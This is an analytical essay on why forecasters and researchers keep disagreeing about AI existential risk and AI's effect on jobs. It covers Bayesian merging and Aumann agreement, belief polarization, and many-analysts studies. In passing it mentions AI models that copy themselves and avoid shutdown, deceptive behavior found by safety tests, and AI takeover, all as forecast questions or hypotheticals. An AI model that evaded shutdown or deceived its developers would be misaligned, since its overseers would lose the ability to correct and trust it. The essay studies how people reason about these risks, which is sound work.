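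The reduction is so small partly because Blake would hardly react to either answer. Yael would react, but if Yael's 31.5% chance of the discovery is right, Yael's estimate should stay the same on average, and the expected gap remains 22.7 points. The expected gap shrinks only if the discovery is less likely than Yael thinks, and even at Blake's 15% it shrinks by less than two points. The two would also move in the same direction rather than meet in the middle, and most of the expected agreement comes from Yael becoming less worried if nothing alarming turns up.

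The median skeptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance of having to make that change. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to news that would raise their estimate to 1%, because the average of their possible later estimates would then exceed 0.1%. The 5% figure therefore results partly from the skeptics' confidence and is weak evidence of how they would respond to a real surprise.

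It also covers only one question at a time, and several alarming results together might change people's minds much more. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the institute asked experts to connect informative questions in simple networks, a method that might help.

### Different evidence for different people

The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. Apart from the METR question, the concerned group's best cruxes included whether major powers would go to war and whether someone would find a theoretical solution to alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. The skeptics' best cruxes included whether there would be progress toward technology that could kill everyone and whether an AI would sway an election on its own initiative.

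Each group's top crux for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic's would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating such a change as a sign that important evidence had appeared, rather than planning to copy people they trusted. Learning from others this way is sensible, but it won't bring two groups closer together if they trust different people.

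Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median member of either group would not change their forecast if the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI before releasing it.

Participants disagreed about what much faster growth would mean for the risk. Asked about a year of more than 15% growth in the world economy by 2070, ten said it would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such a boom would show that people can control powerful AI, and others that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. A boom could therefore settle the economists' argument about growth without settling the argument about risk.

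### The next thousand years

The groups largely agreed about how capable AI will become. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median concerned participant gave an 88% chance.

The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, namely human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. These are the median forecasts:

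| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(The periods don't add up to the bottom row because each figure is a separate median.)

Karger's conclusion that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous is only partly right, because the researchers widened the set of outcomes as well as lengthening the time span. Under the stricter definition, the concerned group's final forecast for 2100 was about 170 times the skeptics'. Under the wider definition, it was less than five times the skeptics' for the same period. In percentage points, however, the gap grew from 20 to 27 under the wider definition, and fell to 10 only when the time span was also lengthened.

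The skeptics expected trouble much later than the concerned group did because they thought some important jobs would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and society might choose not to use powerful AI widely even after someone had built it. Their median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Three skeptics answered "never".

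Nobody has shown that people can forecast centuries ahead, and most research on this kind of forecasting covers two years or less. So the skeptics' 30% is better read as an admission that they don't consider AI safe than as a measurement of the danger.

### Different views of the world

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But the skeptics thought it extraordinary to claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary to claim that people would survive alongside something smarter than themselves. The skeptics tended to list everything that would have to go wrong, and the concerned group everything that would have to go right. One concerned participant called these habits "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning.

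The tournament provides some support for this explanation. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear threats, as one would expect if they differed about how fragile the world is. But Rosenberg and colleagues inferred participants' worldviews from what they wrote, without measuring them directly. The explanation is also attractive partly because misunderstanding and the cruxes for 2030 explained so little. It may well be true, but it is the least tested of the four.

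### Recruitment, sample size and definitions

Who took part may have affected the results of both studies. The adversarial collaboration's search for concerned participants began with recommendations from staff at its funder, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In the tournament, about 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common. Karger recalled that three superforecasters declined to join because they thought the experts were wrong, and suggested that the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks. Both groups could have lost some of their most extreme members this way. The 2023 organizers looked for people who could explain their views well, which is a better way to learn the reasons for those views than to estimate what experts in general believe.

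The researchers also kept the group small so that people would engage deeply, and they acknowledge that 22 participants are too few to rank most of the cruxes reliably. Individual answers were unstable too. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned participants' median estimate was that two AI disasters of increasing deadliness would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. After an hour on a similar question, it was 17%, below the group's initial estimate. The finding that the two sides barely converged is much more reliable than the score of any particular crux.

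Very low probabilities may also be unreliable because people's estimates can change greatly when they see the odds of other rare events. In a related survey, members of the public put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%. After seeing a list of rare events with their true probabilities, the same people gave a median of one in 30 million. When Karger described this result in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the list on experts or superforecasters, so it's hard to know how seriously to take the difference between 0.10% and 0.12%.

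In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to the focus on extinction. Greenblatt largely shared the concerned group's estimates but thought human extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of some kind. A skeptic who argues that a few people would survive any catastrophe has not addressed the risk of extremely bad outcomes short of extinction.

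The report's researchers also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median forecast was 32% in the concerned group and 1% in the skeptical group, so the disagreement isn't only about whether a few people would survive. The question doesn't cover a bloodless takeover, though, and the researchers concede that their definition of an AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are bad. One of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts had moved some of the probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover.

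## Why do prior beliefs survive shared evidence?

The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under certain conditions, two people who start with different beliefs and watch the same stream of data will eventually make the same predictions. Neither the debate over technological unemployment nor the debate over AI risk fully meets those conditions. In the 2023 study of AI risk, participants discussed the same questions for eight weeks and hardly changed their beliefs.

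### When opinions merge

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture for economists, illustrates the idea with a coin. One person starts out expecting heads on 11% of flips, and another expects heads on 89%. If six of the first ten flips are heads, they will then expect 37% and 74%. In a simulation of 600 flips, about 64% came up heads, and by the end the two expected 63.5% and 64.7%. (Strictly, a related theorem explains this convergence when the coin has one fixed bias.)

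Blackwell and Dubins's result covers every event either person could describe, not only the next flip. After 600 flips, the two could still differ by as much as 23 percentage points on a carefully chosen question, such as whether heads will make up more than a certain share of the next million flips. This maximum disagreement shrinks toward zero as data accumulate.

For two people's opinions to merge, both have to see the same data, update by Bayes's rule, and keep receiving data indefinitely. Neither may rule out anything the other considers possible, a condition that mathematicians call absolute continuity. They can otherwise disagree about probabilities as much as they like, but no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Evidence could therefore persuade someone who thinks an AI takeover has a 0.12% chance, but not someone who thinks it is impossible. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014)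 shows that opinions essentially cannot merge without absolute continuity.

The theorem is also weaker than it seems. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, as Bayesians interpret it, the theorem describes what one of the forecasters believes will happen. That forecaster is sure the two will converge, but could be wrong.

### Evidence can widen a gap before closing it

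Suppose the median worried participant and the median skeptic see something ten times as likely if AI will cause an existential catastrophe as if it won't. They agree about that likelihood ratio. Then they see another equally strong and independent piece of evidence, and so on:

| Pieces of evidence | Worried participant | Skeptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.12% | 20 |
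| One | 71% | 1.2% | 70 |
| Two | 96% | 11% | 85 |
| Three | 99.6% | 55% | 45 |
| Four | 99.96% | 92% | 8 |

As with Ana and Ben's boiler, both people update correctly and the ratio between their odds stays the same, here at about 208. But the gap between their probabilities, measured in percentage points, is wider after two pieces of evidence than it was at the start. By the fourth piece, they agree for most practical purposes.

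Real evidence is usually weaker, and people disagree about how strong it is. The 2023 study asked about the discovery of AI models that can copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Yael's answers imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 for this discovery, and Blake's imply about 1.1, so it would have increased the ratio between their odds from about 148 to about 199.

Larger differences of this kind can keep opinions from converging for a very long time. If the worried participant in the table assigns each piece of evidence a ratio of 10 but the skeptic assigns it only 1.5, their estimates will be 71% and 0.18% after one piece, and 99.96% and 0.6% after four. The skeptic is updating in the right direction but would need 17 pieces to reach even odds. By then the worried participant would have been practically certain for years and would probably find the skeptic's caution absurd.

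### Too few cases, and theories that agree so far

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem puts no limit on how long agreement can take. The coin watchers needed hundreds of flips to agree closely, although each of their priors carried only as much weight as nine flips. Economists have only a few episodes of mechanization to learn from, and these weren't like repeated flips of the same coin, because the machines, laws and workers were different each time.

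AI researchers have no existential catastrophes to count, and a year without one is weak evidence about the risk. If someone spreads a 20% risk evenly over the rest of the century, the risk in any one year is about 0.3%. A year without a catastrophe then multiplies the odds of that estimate, relative to no risk at all, by about 0.997. Even if the estimate were 10% a year, it would take seven such years to cut its odds in half.

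More data would not settle a disagreement between two theories that predict the same data. The two groups behind a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, hold rival theories of this kind. The group behind the forecast *AI 2027* expects AI to transform the world within a decade, with continuous progress that speeds up sharply only around the time that AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect the economic effects to be gradual throughout. Both groups therefore expect steady progress before AI automates research, and neither needs to change its mind when it happens. Later evidence would separate the theories, but if the *AI 2027* group is right, people may have little time to react to it.

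The jobs debate has the same difficulty, because many optimists and pessimists disagree mainly about what will happen once machines can do nearly everything. They could agree on every employment forecast for the next five years and still disagree about employment in 2060.

### What the data mean

In the coin example, both people know what a head is evidence for. Researchers rarely know this about their data. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) found that even tiny doubts about how the data relate to the question can leave large and permanent disagreements.

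Some invented numbers make their argument easier to follow. Erin and Farid read an endless series of studies on whether AI reduces the demand for labor. Erin starts out 67% confident that it does, and Farid 33%. Erin expects about 70% of the studies to find job losses if AI does reduce demand, and about 30% if it doesn't. Farid expects about 75% and 25%. Each allows for these shares to be off by one percentage point either way, and for a 1% chance that the studies are worthless, in which case any share of them might find losses.

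After many thousands of studies, exactly 70% have found job losses. Erin expected this if AI reduces the demand for labor, and is now almost certain that it does. Farid expected 75% or 25%, and with so many studies, chance can't explain the difference. The only explanation left is that the studies are worthless, which Farid had given a 1% probability. Farid therefore ignores them and goes back to 33%.

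Erin and Farid now agree that the next study has a 70% chance of finding job losses, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires, but they still disagree about the economy. Each could have foreseen this outcome. Before the first study, Erin was almost sure of learning the truth and almost sure that Farid wouldn't, and Farid was almost sure of the reverse.

Small doubts about how to interpret evidence do not always lead to large disagreements. In Acemoglu and colleagues' main example, the outcome depends on how quickly the probability people assign to a result falls as the result gets further from what they expected. If it falls very fast, as in a bell curve, small doubts leave only small disagreements, but if it falls more slowly, the disagreement can be large. The researchers also show that opinions can move closer together for a long time before separating again, because people first learn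 from coarse patterns that they interpret in the same way, and only later from details that they interpret differently. These findings apply to infinite data, so they can't explain why a few dozen studies have not settled the jobs debate. But they show that people can draw very different conclusions from a study's results even when they disagree only slightly about its methods.

Economists often judge a study's methods partly by its result. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of peer effects, the influence people have on those around them. An economist who thinks these effects are small is more likely to distrust a study that finds large ones. This can be correct reasoning, even though it looks like bias. If a kitchen scale shows nine kilograms for a loaf of bread, it is reasonable to doubt the scale. The economists who doubt that AI caused the fall in young people's employment may be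 reasoning this way about the payroll data, and so may those who dismiss studies that find no effect.

More evidence can even make a claim less convincing. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine inspectors looking for radioactive residue in a country that may have a secret nuclear weapons program. Residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue in every building would suggest that the detector is faulty. Researchers could disagree about AI safety tests for a similar reason. If a test found deceptive behavior in every model from every company, a worried researcher might conclude that all the models share a dangerous flaw, while a skeptic might conclude that the test provokes the behavior.

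### How one event can push people apart

So far, Erin and the skeptic in the table have moved further than the people they disagree with, but nobody has moved in the opposite direction. Psychologists have often observed people moving in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence, and many have called this irrational. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that it can follow from Bayes's rule. In their simplest example, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who plays better.

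In another of the paper's examples, Alice puts the chance that the death penalty deters crime at 80%, and Bob puts it at 20%. Each thinks that most experts disagree with them and that researchers tend to find what they already believe. They then read one study that finds a deterrent effect and one that doesn't. Each attributes the result they disagree with to bias and thinks the researchers would not have found the other result unless it was true. With the paper's numbers, Alice moves to 88% and Bob to 12%.

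An AI accident that people manage to contain could make both sides more certain of what they already believe. In 1991 the psychologist Scott Plous had supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Afterward, each group was more certain of its original view on whether nuclear power is safe. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may regard breakdowns as inevitable and containment as a sign that the safeguards work, while opponents may regard any breakdown as a warning.

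Here is an invented version for AI. The table gives the chance of a contained accident within a year, and both people accept all four numbers:

| | AI will not cause a catastrophe | AI will cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Small failures are normal, and good safeguards contain them | 60% | 30% |
| Small failures are rare unless something is badly wrong | 10% | 50% |

The skeptic gives the top row a 90% chance of being the right description of the world, and the worried researcher gives it 10%. Averaging the rows with these weights, the skeptic puts the chance of a contained accident at 55% if AI is safe and 32% if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 0.58. The worried researcher puts the chances at 15% and 48%, a ratio of 3.2. If they start with a 0.12% and a 20% probability that AI is unsafe, the accident moves them to 0.07% and 44%.

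Reactions to the Hugging Face break-in only partly followed this pattern. Kapoor and Narayanan took some comfort from such incidents, as the skeptic here would, but they also conceded that they had underestimated some risks. Background beliefs influence how people interpret an accident but don't fully determine their interpretation.

Jern and colleagues claim only that the older experiments can't rule out this kind of reasoning, not that the participants used it. They also ran simulations with randomly chosen beliefs, using only the kinds of problem in which rational people can move apart. Beliefs moved apart in about 5% to 12% of cases, depending on the setup. So this explanation works for some events, but anyone who uses it for every piece of unwelcome evidence has reason to doubt their own reasoning.

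The philosopher Kevin Dorst raises a more general objection in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*. A Bayesian's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later, which is the same rule that cruxes have to follow. Dorst argues that people often break it. He imagines Nathan, who has no political opinions yet and gives even odds to the claims that abortion is wrong and that guns increase safety, treating the two as independent. Nathan therefore thinks there is a 50% chance that the claims are both true or both false. But he knows that most Americans who form political opinions accept both or reject both. Suppose he has a 40% chance of joining each side, and would then be at least 70% confident that his side is right about both claims. He should then expect his later confidence that the claims are both true or both false to average at least 56%. A Bayesian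 who expected that would already be at least 56% confident.

Someone who is about to join an AI safety group and can predict that it will make them more worried is in a similar position. Either they should already be more worried, or they expect the group to influence them through something other than evidence. But opinions about AI are less closely correlated with each other than opinions about American politics are, so Dorst's argument in *Rational Polarization* probably applies to fewer people in this debate. Dorst still argues that predictable polarization can be rational, but that background beliefs like those in the chess example can't explain it. He thinks the explanation has to include people who are reasonably unsure what the rational opinion would be.

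### Whom to blame for a failed prediction

People almost never test a theory on its own. To get a prediction from it, they have to add assumptions, and if the prediction fails, the theory or any of the assumptions might be wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine.

In the jobs debate, the assumption that usually takes the blame is about the time businesses need to adopt a technology. Suppose a pessimist is 90% confident that AI will greatly reduce the demand for labor and 60% confident that businesses will adopt it within four years. If both are true, total employment will fall. If either is false, it won't. Four years later, employment has not fallen:

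| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist: AI will reduce the demand for labor | 90% | 78% |
| Pessimist: businesses adopt AI within four years | 60% | 13% |
| Optimist: AI will reduce the demand for labor | 20% | 9% |
| Optimist: businesses adopt AI within four years | 60% | 55% |

The pessimist blames slow adoption for the failure, while the optimist mostly blames the theory. They divide the blame differently because they trusted the theory to different degrees beforehand. Both followed Bayes's rule and gave the failure a likelihood ratio of 0.4, even though the pessimist seems to the optimist to be making excuses.

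An excuse of this kind is reasonable as long as the pessimist becomes less confident in the theory and commits to the view that adoption is slow. If a survey then shows that most businesses adopted AI long ago, the excuse no longer works. A pessimist who needs a new delay every few years should lose some confidence in the theory each time, and one who keeps postponing the date but remains at 90% is ignoring the evidence.

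Optimists about jobs and skeptics about AI risk have excuses too. An optimist who promised new jobs can say that retraining takes time, and a skeptic who predicted that AI would stop improving can say that mathematics and software are special cases. After a year without disaster, worried researchers can say that AI was not yet capable enough. Each of these claims may be true, but it is useful to ask whether the person would have accepted it before the prediction failed, and what else they now expect to see because of it.

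### Where priors come from when data are thin

Most people choose a prior by asking what usually happens in a set of similar cases, called a reference class. Many skeptics about AI risk use past technology as their reference class, while many worried researchers use what happened to other species when a more capable one arrived. The journalist Derek Thompson thinks the fundamental question in the debate is whether AI is normal, as the title *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) suggests. Someone who thinks AI is normal has chosen past technology as the reference class.

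Even people who agree on past technology as the reference class can get very different numbers from it. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. If there have been *n* opportunities for it, the chance that it will happen next time is:

*1 / (n + 2)*

If you count only five technologies as important as AI, none of which destroyed civilization, the rule gives a one-in-seven chance, or 14%. If you count a thousand inventions, it gives about 0.1%. These answers are almost as far apart as the two camps' estimates, although both come from the same rule and the same record of civilization surviving every invention. The difference depends entirely on which inventions resemble AI closely enough to count, and you can't determine that from the record.

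The other reference class has the same problem. Many large animals died out after people reached Australia and the Americas, but rats, pigeons and most insects did not. Someone who compares humanity to a giant kangaroo will worry more about AI than someone who compares it to a rat. People may also differ from all these animals because they are building the more capable species themselves and could decide not to.

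In the jobs debate, optimists tend to compare today's workers with workers displaced by earlier machines, such as weavers, and some pessimists compare them with horses. Both sides know both histories. More research on either could correct some details, but it would not show which of the two a programmer in 2026 more closely resembles.

People also differ in how much they trust a long theoretical argument. Suppose two people have read the same case for an AI catastrophe and neither can find a mistake in it. They agree that the risk is 90% if the argument is sound and 0.03% if it isn't. One gives the argument a 22% chance of being sound, which makes the overall risk 20%. The other thinks only one in a thousand arguments of this kind turns out to be right, which makes the risk 0.12%. A clearer explanation would hardly narrow the gap, because the second person already understands the argument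 and distrusts this kind of reasoning.

This doubt has some support in economics, where Ricardo took years to find the flaw in his own argument about machines. But physicists worked out that a nuclear chain reaction was possible before anyone had produced one, and a person who ignored every argument without a precedent would have dismissed theirs. A success rate of one in a thousand therefore seems too low to me for an argument that many capable critics have examined. Neither example shows how often such arguments are right, though, and nobody has a good list of them from which to calculate the rate.

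### Aumann's theorem

Blackwell and Dubins considered people with different priors who see the same data. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered people with the same prior but different information. He proved that if their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal.

Suppose two people have the same prior, and it is common knowledge that one estimates 20% and the other 0.12%. An observer who has the same prior but knows only what is common knowledge between them can't tell what private information the first person has. But whatever it is, it leads to an estimate of 20%, so the observer's estimate should also be 20%. The same reasoning about the second person gives 0.12%. One observer can't rationally hold both estimates, so the two people must have had different priors, or their estimates were not common knowledge.

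Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin whose bias nobody knows. Two people consider every bias equally likely, and each flips the coin once in private. One sees heads and estimates a two-thirds chance of heads on the next flip. The other sees tails and estimates one-third. When they tell each other their estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both revise their estimates to one-half.

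Reaching agreement gets harder if they flip the coin several times and neither knows how many flips the other had. Somebody who says "two-thirds" might have seen one head, or three heads and a tail. Each may then reasonably give more weight to their own flips, so a single exchange of estimates may not bring them to agreement. As *Public Disagreement* (2012) recounts, the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that repeated exchanges eventually do.

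The assumption of a common prior is much stronger than it looks. Aumann took it from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann wrote that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. But he did not consider this conclusive, since such people may still think the other person has made a systematic mistake.

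### Are persistent disagreements honest?

Cowen and Hanson (2004) argue in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that most disagreements are not honest. They call a disagreement honest if both people respect each other's relevant abilities and say what they really consider most likely, given their information and effort.

Cowen and Hanson first observe that Aumann's theorem still holds if one weakens most of its assumptions. People don't have to be perfectly logical or absolutely sure that they have understood each other. But the theorem fails if they have different priors, so the question is where those differences come from. Cowen and Hanson note that nobody is born with opinions on every topic, but that people could easily be born with a tendency to believe that they reason better than others. Moods, first impressions and other accidents then give people different opinions, and this tendency keeps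 them from giving those opinions up.

Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People readily criticize such self-flattery in others, so by their own standards they shouldn't rely on it. Cowen and Hanson call it dishonest to do so anyway, though they don't accuse people of lying and think most deceive themselves too.

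They also describe a way to recognize the problem. If two honest people with a common prior are exchanging estimates, neither should be able to predict whether the other will reply with a higher or lower estimate than their own. Anyone who could predict this should already have adjusted their estimate. In the AI debate, it is easy to predict that when a worried researcher says 20%, the skeptic will answer with a lower number.

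One reply is that people can have different priors for good reasons. Theorists' views range from there being one correct prior for everybody to no prior being more rational than another. Acemoglu and colleagues showed that learning doesn't guarantee a common prior, and *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* likewise argues that a theory of learning needs substantive restrictions on what people believe. Hanson himself, on his blog Overcoming Bias, treats it as an open question whether reasonable people must have the same prior.

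Hanson's best answer is to ask where a person's prior came from. Suppose a worried researcher admits that they would be a skeptic if they had studied economic history instead of machine learning, and that their choice of field was an accident that had nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous. They then have little reason to favor the prior they ended up with. This is a strong argument against keeping a prior merely because it is yours. It has less force if the researcher can explain why machine learning is a better guide to this question, though the skeptic can usually give a similar explanation for economic history.

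Another reply is that the two sides may not trust each other's judgment. A superforecaster might think that specialists exaggerate the importance of their own subject, and a specialist might think that superforecasters don't understand AI. Cowen and Hanson answer that who is more reliable is also a factual question, so honest people should converge on that too. This answer works well for witnesses who disagree about the age of a car, since they can compare their eyesight, but less well for forecasts about 2100, because nobody has a record of accuracy over such long periods.

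The philosopher Harvey Lederman rejects the usual interpretation of Aumann's theorem. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, he shows that Aumann's proof needs more than a common prior. It must also be common knowledge what that prior is, that everyone updates on it correctly and only on true information, and that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. He constructs examples in which one of these assumptions is slightly weaker and two people with the same prior openly disagree. Everyone in these examples reasons correctly, but this is not common knowledge among them.

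This kind of uncertainty is common in the AI debate. When a worried researcher hears that a skeptic's estimate is 0.12%, they can't easily tell whether the skeptic knows something important, chose a different reference class or made a mistake, and each possibility calls for a different response. A researcher who isn't sure which explanation is right can honestly keep their estimate some distance from the skeptic's. But it is hard to justify not moving at all, because that would require certainty that the skeptic's estimate contains no information.

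## How much of the disagreement comes from interests, training and company?

Experts who have argued for long enough may start trying to explain why the other side disagrees. An economist might say that AI safety researchers chose their field because they were already afraid of AI. A safety researcher might answer that economists learned at university to expect markets to correct themselves. If these explanations are right, part of the disagreement has little to do with the evidence, and more evidence may not resolve it. Researchers have tested some of them, with mixed results.

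### Tougher on unwelcome evidence

Alice and Bob, who both grew more confident after reading the same two studies of the death penalty, resemble the participants in a real experiment. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two supposed studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Participants rated the study they agreed with as more convincing and better done. They also reported holding their original views more strongly afterward, which left the two sides further apart.

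Psychologists call this uneven scrutiny biased assimilation, and later research supports it. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, try harder to refute them and judge them weaker.

The claim that mixed evidence drives people apart has held up less well. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found plenty of biased assimilation. They also found polarization over capital punishment when participants reported how their own attitudes had changed, but people aren't always good judges of that. Someone who has just criticized a study may feel more certain without having changed their opinion. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) distinguishes between moving from a moderate view to an extreme one and forming a moderate view after starting out neutral.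 It calls the first change "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence.

Biased assimilation may help explain why participants in the 2023 study of AI risk hardly changed their views, but it is hard to distinguish from reasonable doubt about a surprising result.

### Same data, different answers

Experts also produce evidence, and their choices can affect what they find. To see how much, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 soccer players and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for the darkest-skinned players.

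The answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine did not. This range makes the teams look more divided than they were, because the two highest estimates were very imprecise and the next highest was 1.71. The question was also ambiguous. One team could compare how often the two groups got red cards, while another could ask whether referees treated otherwise similar players from the two groups differently when they played in the same position.

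Team leaders had said beforehand what they expected to find. The correlation between their expectations and their results was 0.14, which could easily be chance. By the final report, the correlation between their beliefs and their results was 0.43, because many had changed their minds in the direction of their results. The analysts seem to have followed the data more than their expectations, although with 29 teams a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed.

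In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test a more political hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and healthcare. A quarter of the estimates showed a significant negative effect and 17% a significant positive one. But nearly all the estimates were close to zero, as Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) point out in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*. In *Reply to Mathur et al*, Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023) agree that effect sizes matter, but note that 28.5% of the teams' written conclusions still supported the hypothesis.

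Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, adds that the teams were testing several hypotheses rather than one, because they could choose among six measures of policy support. He also notes that much of the variation was between results from the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

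Economists studying AI and jobs can often arrive at different numbers without any hidden motive. For example, reasonable people can disagree about whether to adjust for education when they measure the payroll gap for young workers, and the choice makes a large difference to the result.

### Do researchers find what they hope for?

The teams in the immigration study had also said whether they wanted tougher or more relaxed immigration laws. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) compared these answers with the results of 71 of the teams. Teams that favored immigration found that its average effect on support for social policies was 0.014, and teams that opposed it found an average effect of −0.019, where zero means no effect.

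That difference is tiny, but it grew to 0.085 when the researchers adjusted for the teams' backgrounds, mainly their academic disciplines. About two-thirds of the larger gap came from combinations of five decisions, such as whether to count the immigrants living in a country or those arriving each year. Other participants, who read descriptions of the methods but not the results, gave lower marks to teams with strong views on either side than to moderate teams. Borjas and Breznau suggest that researchers may stop looking once they find a result that makes an appealing story.

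Only nine of the 71 teams opposed immigration, so a few teams can change the result. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026), Auspurg and Brüderl argue that Borjas and Breznau's coding of disciplines effectively removed 80 estimates by four teams that contradicted the theory. With those estimates restored, the effect is no longer significant. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny making a coding error and stand by their conclusions.

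Borjas and Breznau and their critics disagree about which analyses are reasonable, the same problem they set out to study. Borjas and Breznau found an effect of researchers' politics on their results in 88% of 883 models, using a lenient standard of significance. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post by their critics, reports one in only 3 of 84. I would trust the effect more if it had been visible before the adjustment for discipline, or if there were a clear reason why that adjustment should reveal it. Researchers' politics may well influence their results, but this study is weak evidence that they do. The effect could be larger in debates about jobs and AI risk, though, because many experts there are defending published positions and none of the study's participants were.

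### How honest researchers can form camps

Researchers can also split into lasting camps because of whom they trust, even when they don't favor any particular answer. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman adapted an economic model to show how scientists reach agreement. The simulated scientists choose between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each starts with a random opinion of the new treatment, uses whichever treatment seems better, and shares the results. According to *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), groups that treat everyone's evidence alike always reach a consensus, but it can be wrong if everyone gives up on the new treatment too early.

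In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) made one change, so that scientists trust results less when they come from someone with a different opinion. Suppose Gita and Hugo are doctors, and the new treatment works either 60% or 40% of the time. Gita thinks there is a 60% chance that it is better. Hugo puts the chance at 20%, so only Gita uses it. She tries it on ten patients and it works for seven. This result is about five times as likely if the new treatment is better, so Gita moves to 88%. If Hugo trusted her completely, he would move to 56% and start using it too.

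But Hugo ignores anyone whose opinion is at least 50 percentage points from his own. Gita is 40 points away, so he has lost four-fifths of his trust in her. Before hearing from her, he would have given her exact result an 8% chance. Full trust would raise this to 100%, but with only a fifth of that trust he raises it to 26%. His estimate for the new treatment would be 56% if the report is accurate and 17% if it isn't, so he ends up at 27%:

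*0.26 × 56% + 0.74 × 17% = 27%*

Hugo has moved in the right direction, but Gita has moved further, and they are now 61 points apart. From now on he ignores her results, however good they are. He won't find out the truth himself either, because he doesn't use the new treatment.

Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half of the groups split permanently, 40% agreed on the truth and 10% agreed on the wrong answer. They warn against taking the exact percentages seriously, and they count a group as split even if only one member holds out. When scientists trusted each other less the more their beliefs differed, but trust never fell to zero, the groups eventually agreed, though this typically took two or three times as long. Greater distrust also left more scientists with the wrong belief.

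They had Lyme disease in mind. Most physicians think a short course of antibiotics cures the infection, while a minority give much longer courses for what they call chronic Lyme. Both sides treat similar patients and can read the same papers, but the majority regard the minority as quacks, and the minority suspect the majority of serving industry.

The model plausibly describes part of the AI risk debate. People who doubt that an AI would deceive its developers have little reason to spend years testing for deception. Worried researchers therefore probably produce much of the evidence, and skeptics can discount it for that reason. In the 2023 study, each group's best crux was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The model fits the jobs debate less well, because both sides use the same government statistics and payroll records.

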